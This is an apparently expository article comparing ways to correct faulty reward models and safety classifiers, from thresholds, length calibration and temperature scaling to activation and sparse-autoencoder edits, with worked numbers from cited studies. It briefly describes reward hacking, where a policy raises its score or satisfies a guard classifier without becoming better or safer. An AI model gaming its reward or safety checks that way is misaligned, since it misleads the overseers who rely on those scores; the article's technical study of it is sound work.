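# Patching Deployed Reward Models and Safety Classifiers Versus Retraining Them

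## Reward models, safety classifiers and the places where each can be corrected

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's response a numerical score as a proxy for human preference. A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels a prompt or response as allowed or disallowed. Chatbot developers use reward models mostly while training a language model, and safety classifiers mostly after release, to block harmful requests and answers.

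Reward models and safety classifiers both pick up faults from their training data. A reward model may give long answers higher scores whatever their content, and a classifier may block a harmless question about a video game because it contains the word "kill". Developers often discover such faults only after the model is in use. They can then patch the model, which means correcting it without further gradient training, for instance by adjusting its scores or editing its internal activations. They can also retrain it, which means changing its weights by further training, anywhere from light fine-tuning to training from scratch. With reward models, developers can also keep correcting the reward while the language model is still training on it.

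### How a reward model works

Training starts from comparisons. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, see one prompt with two responses and mark the better one. To turn these choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is

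P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so a score of 4.5 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores.

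The network is usually an existing language model with a small linear layer, the reward head, added to produce the score. It reads the prompt and the response together, and at the last token it holds a hidden state h, a long list of numbers that encodes what it has computed about the text. The reward head reduces that list to one number:

r = w·h + b.

Here w is a vector of the same length as h (4,096 entries in one widely used eight-billion-parameter model) and b is a constant. The network's computations about a response affect the score only through this weighted sum. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, therefore treats w as the natural axis for explaining a response's score. Some reward models are built differently. ArmoRM, which Nadaf also examined, has 19 separate objectives and weights them according to the prompt. The generative reward models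 that Wu (2025) surveys in *Sailing by the Stars* write their assessments as critiques.

A reward model can score a false answer above a true one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that one reward model gave to three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false answer, with an added remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead of 0.18 over the correct answer corresponds to only about a 54 percent probability of being preferred. How much harm such a small error does depends on how the scores reach the language model.

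### How a reward reaches a policy

The policy is the language model that developers train or select with the scores. In best-of-N selection, the simplest arrangement, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Given the three answers about the cat, this procedure always returns the long false one, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others.

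Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Human annotators can supply the pairs, but a reward model can too: it scores several responses, and the best and worst of them become a pair. The training loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ),

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β sets how closely the policy must stay to that copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with a ratio of probabilities in the place of the score. Plain DPO gives every pair equal weight, so a narrow lead counts for as much as a wide one. In the example the long false answer becomes "chosen" and the short false answer "rejected", and the true one drops out of the data altogether.

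Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for it, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt and each response i gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from the starting model limit the changes. The cat answers would get advantages of about −0.65 for the true one, −0.76 for the short false one and +1.41 for the long false one. A score gap of 0.18 has become an advantage gap of about two because the formula divides by the spread of scores in the group, which was tiny. Real groups are larger than three, but the arithmetic is the same, and over thousands of prompts a small,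 consistent bias in the scores can become a regular pattern in the policy's responses. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score in this way without getting better at what the score should measure.

A patch that adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt therefore has no effect under best-of-N, DPO or GRPO. To have an effect, a patch has to change the differences between those scores.

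### How a safety classifier works

Safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the number of examples varies widely. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that compares many guardrails, lists 13,997 training samples for the first Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. WildGuard's training set falls between the two. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that it contains 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 prompts with responses, with labels in 13 risk categories.

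Many safety classifiers are language models that write their verdict as text. The instructions reproduced in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) list the forbidden categories, then require "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the violated categories on the second. Other classifiers have a head much like that of a reward model. In the standard form, described in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), the final hidden state x gives a logit z = W·x + b, the sigmoid turns the logit into a probability σ(z), and the classifier flags the text when that probability exceeds a threshold τ. This happens when the logit exceeds ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 2.2 for a threshold of 0.9. Adding a constant to every logit therefore changes which texts a classifier blocks, although the same shift is harmless in a reward model.

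A classifier can let harmful content through (a false negative) or block a harmless request (a false positive). *UniGuard* (2026) warns that false positives may unfairly affect users whose language or context differs from the training data.

Reward models and safety classifiers overlap, since a classifier's output can also serve as a reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses Qwen3Guard this way in reinforcement learning to make a policy safer. The final safety evaluation used WildGuard and a large language model as judges instead of Qwen3Guard, because the policy might have learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard without becoming safer.

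### Where developers can intervene

Corrections can be made at several points between the model's output and its weights. The closest to the output is the threshold, which matters chiefly for classifiers. Kezins and colleagues compare two ways to set it. The first picks the value that best balances harmful texts caught against harmless texts flagged. The second lowers the threshold until the classifier catches every known harmful example in the test set. For a classifier built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, the second method raised the certified coverage of harmful regions from 55 to 100 percent. A lower threshold also blocks more harmless requests. If a harmless text scores higher than a harmful one, no threshold can block the harmful text and allow the harmless one, because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores.

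A calibration layer is a function that adjusts a model's output score without changing the model. It can be a simple length penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) subtracts λ points for every hundred tokens of a response, with λ set to 4 or 8. More elaborate versions estimate from data how the score varies with length and subtract that estimate.

Further in lie the reward head and the activations. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction p in the hidden state along which an unwanted attribute varies. They average the hidden states of responses that have the attribute, subtract the average for responses that lack it, and scale the result to length one. Then they replace h with

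h − α(p·h)p

just before the reward head. The edit strength α sets how much of the component along p to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. Because the head is linear, developers get exactly the same scores if they leave h alone and replace w with w − α(w·p)p. At the last layer, then, editing the activations and editing the head are one operation in two places. Earlier in the network the equivalence breaks down, since the layers in between are not linear.

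An adapter is a small trainable module that developers attach to a frozen model. Aegis-Guard, for example, has two versions, Defensive and Permissive, both trained from Llama Guard with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Because this requires gradient training, it counts as a light form of retraining, not a patch. The most thorough option is to retrain all the weights.

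| Point of correction | Access it needs | Data it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Output probabilities | Labelled harmful and harmless texts, enough to count both kinds of error | Reset one number |
| Calibration layer | Output scores | Scored responses and a measure of the attribute, often without human labels | Remove the function |
| Reward head | The head's weights and the hidden states that enter it | Examples with and without the attribute | Restore the saved vector |
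| Activations | The model's computation as it runs | Examples with and without the attribute | Switch the edit off |
| Adapter | The weights, and hardware for training | New labelled texts or preference pairs | Detach it, unless its makers have merged it into the weights |
| All weights | The weights, and more hardware | Corrected training data, usually mixed with older data to preserve other skills | Go back to a saved earlier copy |

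A customer who reaches a model only through a provider's interface can use at most the threshold and the calibration layer, and only if the interface returns scores. An activation edit can require little data. For one test, Fein and colleagues fitted the direction on answers to 293 prompts. Undoing a correction, as described in the last column, restores the reward model or classifier, but a policy that has already trained on the corrected reward keeps what it learned. Reversing the correction also reverses its effect on future answers only under best-of-N selection.

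### Audit and policy-induced distributions

Before developers adopt a correction they test it on a fixed collection of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues call this the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the responses that a policy writes to such prompts, and the case that matters most is a policy that has trained against the corrected reward. The two differ because training moves the policy towards whatever now scores well. In theory the best policy under a reward r, with a penalty for straying from the starting model, is

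π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

so any change to r that alters the differences between responses also alters which responses the policy writes.

In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 600 steps of GRPO with the length penalty in place. The trained policy wrote shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence than before and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. An auditor with a file of stored answers could have confirmed that the penalty lowered the scores of long ones, but could not have detected the other two changes, because the stored answers came from before the training.

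Two of the benchmarks that researchers use most often, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, use stored responses and so belong to the audit side of this divide. RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so guessing earns 25 percent. RM-Bench, the source of the cat example, pairs right answers with wrong ones in several styles. The right answer has more detail or Markdown formatting in the Easy split, and the wrong answer does in the Hard split. In 2024, leading reward models reached only 46.6 percent on such Hard comparisons, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

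AlpacaEval tests the policy's own writing. The policy answers 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The score is the policy's win rate. Judges favour long answers too, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) also adds a calibration layer, a regression fitted to the judge's verdicts that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

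People disagree on four questions when deciding whether to patch a faulty model, retrain it, or keep correcting the reward during training. The first is whether a fix still works once users bring new kinds of prompts or developers change the underlying model. The second is how fixes affect each other, since most models have more than one fault and a patch for length bias may interfere with a patch for overconfidence. The third is how much of the original bias, or of some new one, a policy still learns from the corrected reward. The fourth is whether anyone outside the team that made a correction can tell what it changed.

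## The case for correcting scores and leaving the model alone

Adjusting a model's output is the lightest correction a developer can make. It needs no access to the weights, the arithmetic runs on an ordinary computer, and the developer still has the raw scores if the adjustment turns out badly. It can also be easy to inspect. A length correction, for example, is a single curve that an engineer can plot and check by eye. Retraining costs more and can change the model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the fault.

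These advantages matter only if the adjusted scores are better than the raw ones. For reward models, the best evidence that adjustment can improve scores is *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which corrected length bias in 33 models without retraining them.

### Subtracting the effect of length

The method treats a reward model's score as the sum of two parts:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(c(x)).

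Here x is a prompt with its response, c(x) is the length of the response in characters, b is a bonus that depends only on that length, and r* is the score without the bonus. Nobody can observe r* or b on its own, so Huang and colleagues separate them by assuming that, across a large, varied collection of responses, long ones are on average no better than short ones. If so, r* has the same average at every length, and any trend in the scores as responses get longer must come from b. They also assume that b changes gradually with length and that the collection has enough responses of about every length.

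Huang and colleagues then estimate b with locally weighted regression, which gives more stable results than averaging the scores of all answers of similar length. Averaging would also require someone to decide how close the lengths must be. For each answer, the procedure takes the part of the collection closest to it in length (a third, by default) and fits a straight line of score against length, giving the nearest answers the most weight. The line's value at the answer's own length is the estimate of b. The procedure repeats the fit three times, each time giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the line, and subtracts the final estimate from the raw score.

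Suppose answers of about 500 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of about 2,000 characters score 2.2. A long answer that scores 2.5 ranks above a short one that scores 1.6. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves 0.3 for the long answer, which was only slightly better than usual for its length, and 0.6 for the short one, so the order reverses.

The procedure uses lengths and scores and needs no human labels. Huang and colleagues calibrated 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred answers were enough for some improvement.

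They tested it on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, which has 2,985 prompts with one better and one worse response each. The paper's headline result, an average gain of 3.11 points across the 33 reward models, came from applying a plain length penalty and then the regression. The regression alone gained 2.93 points and made five of the models worse, none by much more than a point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, and models that had little length bias before the correction had few of their rankings reversed. The same procedure works on other measurable features. Correcting for Markdown headers, lists and bold text gained 1.86 points, and correcting for Markdown and length together gained 2.58, less than correcting for length alone.

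Some of the gain may come from RewardBench itself. Always picking the shorter response gets 60 percent of its comparisons right, and 90 percent in the Chat Hard subset, so a correction can score well by overcorrecting for length. Huang and colleagues got their best average result when they multiplied the estimated bias by 1.4 before subtracting it.

### A plain length penalty

The older alternative is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character, commonly 0.001 points. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the long false answer led the true one by 0.18, so it would lose its lead if it were more than 180 characters longer. The method needs no collection of answers and no regression, and it already improved many of the 33 models on RewardBench.

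The penalty's weakness is its fixed rate. Reward models score on different scales, so a penalty that is large for one model may be negligible for another. Huang and colleagues had eight reward models judge answers on AlpacaEval, and measured how much a language model's win rate changed when it was told to answer briefly or in detail. With the penalty, their index of this change ranged from 12.1 to 37.8 percent across the eight reward models. With the regression, it stayed between 9.0 and 11.8 percent, because the regression takes its scale from the scores. Policies trained on the regression-corrected scores also won more length-controlled comparisons than policies trained on the raw scores.

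### The re-test on RM-Bench

RM-Bench is a harder test for these corrections because style favours the right answer in its Easy split and the wrong one in its Hard split. In the Normal split, both answers have the same style. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested both length corrections on RM-Bench in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, as baselines for their own method, which edits individual neurons. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that two reward models, FsfairX and GRM, each got right.

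| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| GRM | None | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
| GRM | Regression | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 |

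With the regression, FsfairX gained 30 points on Hard and lost 29 on Easy, and its overall score, the mean of the three splits, stayed the same. FsfairX got about 76 percent right on Normal, where style can't help or hurt, so part of its original 88 percent on Easy came from a bias that happened to favor the right answer, and losing that part isn't damage. A correction that removed only the bias would have brought both Easy and Hard to about 76 percent. The regression overcorrected, leaving FsfairX 20 points better on Hard than on Easy, which means that its corrected scores favor short, plain answers about half as strongly as the raw scores disfavored them.

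GRM came much closer to the ideal, with all three splits between 67 and 70 percent. So the method doesn't always overcorrect, but the overall score doesn't help detect when it does, because that score changed by less than one point for both models.

The same correction looked like a clear success for FsfairX on RewardBench. Shinoda and colleagues found that the model's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.0 percent when the better response was shorter, and fell only from 95.1 to 93.5 percent when it was longer. GRM, which had little length bias on that benchmark, got slightly worse overall.

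The overcorrection may occur because the regression pools answers to different prompts. Some prompts call for long answers that also tend to score high, so the pooled trend mixes differences between prompts with the effect of length among answers to the same prompt. Only the effect within a prompt matters when a reward model is used to pick the best of several responses. Lamparth and colleagues found that the calibration cut the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over five reward models. But the average correlation within a prompt rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on one set of prompts and from 0.076 to 0.096 on another.

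The assumption that length and quality are unrelated can also be false. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a model that scored 16,384 attempts at reasoning problems. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of the attempts to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Accuracy fell similarly, from 0.92 to 0.14, because a model that is stuck on a problem tends to keep writing. Most of the length trend in the scores therefore reflected real differences in accuracy, and subtracting all of it would have removed much of the information the scores gave about which attempts were correct. Huang and colleagues allow for such cases with the same multiplying constant, which a developer can set below 1. To choose it well, the developer needs to know how much of the trend is real, which requires more than the scores and lengths.

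Even a perfectly estimated length correction can't reorder two answers of the same length, because both get the same adjustment. This is why accuracy on Normal barely changed for either model. In the cat example, a length correction could push the long false answer below the true one, but the short false answer would remain 0.01 points behind the true one, because the correction doesn't make the reward model any better at judging physics.

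### Rescaling a classifier's probabilities

The most common way to correct a safety classifier's scores without changing the model is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the sigmoid turns the logit into a probability. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. Classifiers built on language models are usually overconfident, so T tends to be above 1, which pulls the probabilities towards 0.5.

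If a classifier gives a text a logit of 2.0, the probability is 0.88. Rescaling with a temperature of 2 reduces the logit to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73. The classifier still blocks the text if its threshold is 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.8 it now allows text that it blocked before the rescaling.

The order of the texts stays the same, because dividing two numbers by the same positive T never changes which is larger. More exactly,

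σ(z / T) > τ whenever z > T · ln(τ / (1 − τ)), and only then.

At a threshold of 0.5, changing the temperature doesn't affect which texts the classifier blocks. With a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 2, the classifier blocks texts with a logit above 2.77, or a raw probability above 0.94. The developer could get the same decisions by applying a threshold of 0.94 to the original logits' probabilities. If a classifier gives a harmless question about a video game a higher logit than a real threat, no temperature will put them in the right order.

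Correcting scores improves calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80 percent of the time on texts it labels with 80 percent confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

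In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with the best temperatures ranging from 2.7 to 9.0. It didn't change the models' decisions, some of which were poor. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Scaling also didn't change the order of the items by confidence, so if a fixed share of the least certain items goes to human review, the same ones are sent. Sending the half that Gemma-2-9B was least sure of to a reviewer would cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3 to 8.4 percent, with or without scaling.

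Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found much smaller gains when they calibrated purpose-built guardrails in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They examined nine guardrails on 12 benchmarks. The table shows the average calibration error, in percent, for the six that classify prompts.

| Guardrail | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
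|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |

The choice of fitting data probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest, a small benchmark with many harmless prompts that look dangerous, and applied them to every benchmark. Llama Guard's calibration error fell from 20.5 to 9.4 percent on XSTest, but little of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks. MD-Judge, which classifies responses, started with the lowest average error of all nine models, and the temperature fitted on XSTest raised that error from 11.4 to 14.5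 percent.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guardrail a prompt with no content, here a single space, and records the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". The developer then divides later probabilities by these two values and rescales them to add up to one. This adds a separate constant to each class's logit, so it can change decisions. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5 percent probability of being safe, so after the correction it flags any prompt whose raw probability of being unsafe is above 0.5 percent. Its calibration error fell from 6.3 to 0.1 percent on the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on OpenAI's moderation set, which also contains many harmless texts.

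### Choosing a threshold

A developer who wants different decisions from the same classifier has to move the threshold, and calibrated probabilities make it easier to decide where. If missing a harmful text is λ times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag every text whose probability of being harmful exceeds 1 / (1 + λ). That threshold is 0.5 when both errors are equally bad and about 0.09 when a miss is ten times as bad. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, however. Half of the items in Hu's test were harmful, and a classifier calibrated on such a mixture will give probabilities that are too high for traffic in which harmful texts are rare.

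Good calibration on average also doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out. Its method leaves the classifier's scores unchanged and looks for a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate on legitimate activity below a chosen limit. A language model prompted to act as a classifier may produce only a handful of distinct scores, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

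Retraining can improve calibration as a side effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) compared temperature scaling with further training that makes a guardrail's verdicts more stable when the wording of a text changes. The retrained guardrails lost no accuracy and were calibrated about as well as the rescaled ones or better. Their verdicts were also more stable, which temperature scaling cannot achieve.

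### A precedent from fairness research

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have faced a similar choice since at least 2016. For example, a classifier that predicts people's income may make more errors for one ethnic group than for another. One remedy leaves the classifier alone and gives each group its own threshold. This is equivalent to adding a separate constant to each group's scores, much as length calibration subtracts an amount for each length. Other remedies change the training data or the training objective, and hundreds of papers reported that these worked better than thresholds.

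Cruz and Hardt (2023) checked these reports in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* by training 11,000 models on six datasets of census and health-survey records. They argued that earlier comparisons had often used different base models for different methods, and had required thresholds to equalize error rates exactly while other methods did so only roughly. To make the models comparable, they first reset each one's group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of equality. At every level, that model matched or beat all the others. One of the training-time methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

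There is a theoretical reason for this result. Hardt and two co-authors proved in 2016 that if a classifier's scores are close to the best possible predictions from the data, group thresholds are close to the best way of equalizing error rates. Cruz and Hardt think standard methods probably get that close on tables of census data, but they didn't test text or images.

Later work on tabular data mostly supports this, except where the gap between groups is already small. In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), thresholds on a simple logistic regression gave better trade-offs than a training-time method on a well-known income dataset. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tried setting a different threshold for each group on eight prediction tasks. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it was large, and the five failures disappeared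 when Narla left out tiny groups or fitted the thresholds on separate data. Where the gap was already close to zero, the thresholds widened it in three cases out of four.

The argument for changing only the output applies to reward models and guardrails to the extent that their scores are already good. A reward model that gets only half of RM-Bench's Hard comparisons right doesn't meet that condition, and FsfairX got a quarter of the comparisons wrong even when style played no part. Group thresholds also require knowing which group each case belongs to. The length of a response can always be measured, but website comments don't come with labels for the groups they mention.

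Google DeepMind researchers ran into both problems in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a study of toxicity classifiers built on the language model PaLM 2. When they prompted the model to classify comments, it wrongly flagged harmless comments relating to Muslims 1.89 times as often as harmless comments relating to Christians. For a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the ratio was 2.24. Since they had no group labels at decision time, they trained a separate small model to add a correction to the logits. This reduced the gap for both kinds of classifier without much loss of accuracy. Adding a fairness term to the training loss generally worked better for the small classifier, but they couldn't do this for the prompted model because it had no training step to change.

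## The case for editing the model's internal representations

Correcting a reward model's scores requires a feature that a program can measure, such as the number of characters or bold phrases in a response. Some faults have no such measure. Many reward models, for example, give lower scores to answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure", but people hedge in too many ways for a word count to catch them all. Even for length, Huang and colleagues' regression removed the trend across prompts but not among answers to the same prompt.

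Researchers who edit a model's internals believe they can avoid both problems. They argue that a developer can use a few hundred pairs of responses that differ in one attribute to find where the model encodes that attribute, then remove its influence on the score without any training. The developer can edit a direction in the hidden state, sparse autoencoder features, individual neurons or the reward head.

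### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues edit the hidden state h just before it enters the reward head. To find a direction for length, they used grade-school maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. A Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct answer per problem, averaging 171 words. The same model then rewrote each of these answers at about 477 words. The direction p is the average hidden state of the long answers minus that of the short ones, scaled to a unit vector. Both sets of answers correctly solve the same problems, so the difference between the averages should reflect little besides length.

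Removing the direction p from the hidden state h with strength α has the same effect on the scores as changing the head's weights from w to w − α(w·p)p. A toy model whose hidden state has only two numbers, quality and length, shows how this can work. Suppose w = (1, 0.8). A correct short answer at (2, 1) scores 2.8, and a wrong long one at (1, 3) scores 3.4, so the wrong answer wins. Removing the direction (0, 1) with α = 1 changes w to (1, 0). The scores become 2 and 1, and the correct answer wins.

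Now suppose that the long examples behind the estimate were also better answers, on average 1.5 units higher in quality and 2 units longer. The difference (1.5, 2), scaled to a unit vector, is p = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·p = 0.6 + 0.64 = 1.24, and removing that direction from w gives w − 1.24p = (0.256, −0.192).

| Answer | Quality, length | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
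|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2, 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, long | 1, 3 | 3.4 | 1 | −0.32 |
| Correct, long | 2, 3 | 4.4 | 2 | −0.064 |
| Wrong, short | 1, 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.16 |

Editing with the badly estimated direction still corrects the ranking of the pair that revealed the fault, so a developer who tested only such pairs would approve the edit. But the edit has also removed three quarters of the weight on quality and turned the preference for length into a penalty, so a wrong short answer now scores higher than a correct long one. Collecting more pairs wouldn't help if they all had the same flaw.

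Edit strength also matters. With the correct direction (0, 1), the weight on length becomes 0.8(1 − α). The correct short answer scores higher than the wrong long one once α exceeds 0.375, and the correct long answer scores higher than the wrong short one until α reaches 1.5. The edit therefore works across a wide range of strengths in the toy model, but the range can be narrower in real reward models.

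### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tried the projection on five reward models. One of them, an older model built on DeBERTa, had the familiar length bias. It ranked the correct maths answer above the incorrect one 49.5 percent of the time when the correct answer was short and 83.7 percent when it was long. After the edit, the figures were 45.8 and 46.6 percent. The edit had removed the length bias, but the model no longer appeared able to judge mathematics.

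The four newer models had the opposite fault. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the correct answer 81.2 percent of the time when it was short and only 56.2 percent when it was long, probably because its makers curated the training data to discourage long answers. The edit raised accuracy on long correct answers to 75.5 percent and left accuracy on short ones almost unchanged. A fixed length penalty would have made this model worse. The projection works in both cases because it removes the head's weight along the direction, whether positive or negative. It helped Skywork-Llama-8B less, raising accuracy on long correct answers only from 67.7 to 69.8 percent, a change too small to rule out chance.

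The projection also reduced length bias more than the regression did among answers to the same prompt. When each reward model scored 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the projection cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.103 to 0.035, whereas the regression didn't reduce it at all. On maths problems, the projection cut it from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of the reward models' chosen answers that were correct rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

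For hedging, the contrasting responses were "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", with the same question and the same X. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. The edit had a larger effect on wrong answers. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the blunt one 0.7 percent of the time before the edit and 60.2 percent afterwards.

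Ideally, a reward model would favor the direct version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. The edited models moved towards this, but the edit also had a drawback. Fein and colleagues divided questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by whether the reward model could pick out the right answer. Where Skywork-Llama-8B could, it preferred the direct version of that answer 99.7 percent of the time before the edit and 65.4 percent after. Where it couldn't, the figure fell from 98.6 to 33.7 percent. Its preference now depends much more on whether it can identify the right answer, which is an improvement. But for about a third of the questions it can answer, it now scores the hedged version of a correct answer higher than the direct one.

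The edits did little visible damage elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 percent before any edit, 69.3 percent after the length edit and 70.1 percent after the hedging edit. However, the statistical test for harm would not have caught a modest loss, because it allowed a drop of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on that benchmark's leaderboard.

### How strong the edit should be

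The clearest evidence that edit strength matters comes from a test of stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then calculated the rank correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the reward model had identified the correct answer. A correlation of 0 means the preferred level carries no information about correctness. The edit removed three directions, one for each level.

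| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Skywork-Qwen-8B became the best calibrated model in the test at α = 1, but the correlation nearly vanished at α = 1.5. Raising α above 1 is risky because the edited head keeps 1 − α of its original weight along each direction, so at 1.5 it has half the original weight with the opposite sign.

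The two models built on Llama did best at half strength, and removing the directions entirely made them worse than before the edit. Both were fairly well calibrated to begin with. Fein and colleagues think the preference for high confidence is partly justified in such models, because the same directions carry information about whether the answer is correct. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of model they have, so they need questions with known answers to choose α, even if they can automatically generate the pairs used to find the directions.

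### Switching off features of a sparse autoencoder

Averaging hidden states can mix an attribute with whatever happens to accompany it. A sparse autoencoder can separate them first. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Many features respond to something a person can recognize. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for several open models, so a developer who uses one of those models doesn't have to train one.

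Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used them to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown formatting. First they had a language model write answers in Markdown and then strip out the markup while keeping every word. After filtering they had 500 such pairs, divided equally among chat, reasoning, mathematics and code. They ran both versions through the reward model, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and took the difference. A feature ranked high if its average difference was large and varied little from pair to pair:

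score = average difference / (variation + ε),

where they first rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They kept the ten highest-ranking features. Whenever the reward model scores a new response, SteerRM sets those features to zero, rebuilds the hidden state from the rest and passes the result to the next layer.

A developer can look up what the chosen features respond to, which is an advantage over an unlabelled direction. One high-ranking feature in layer 3 responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Another, in layer 1, responds to headings and code blocks, but mostly in software documentation, so switching it off may also remove some information about the text's subject.

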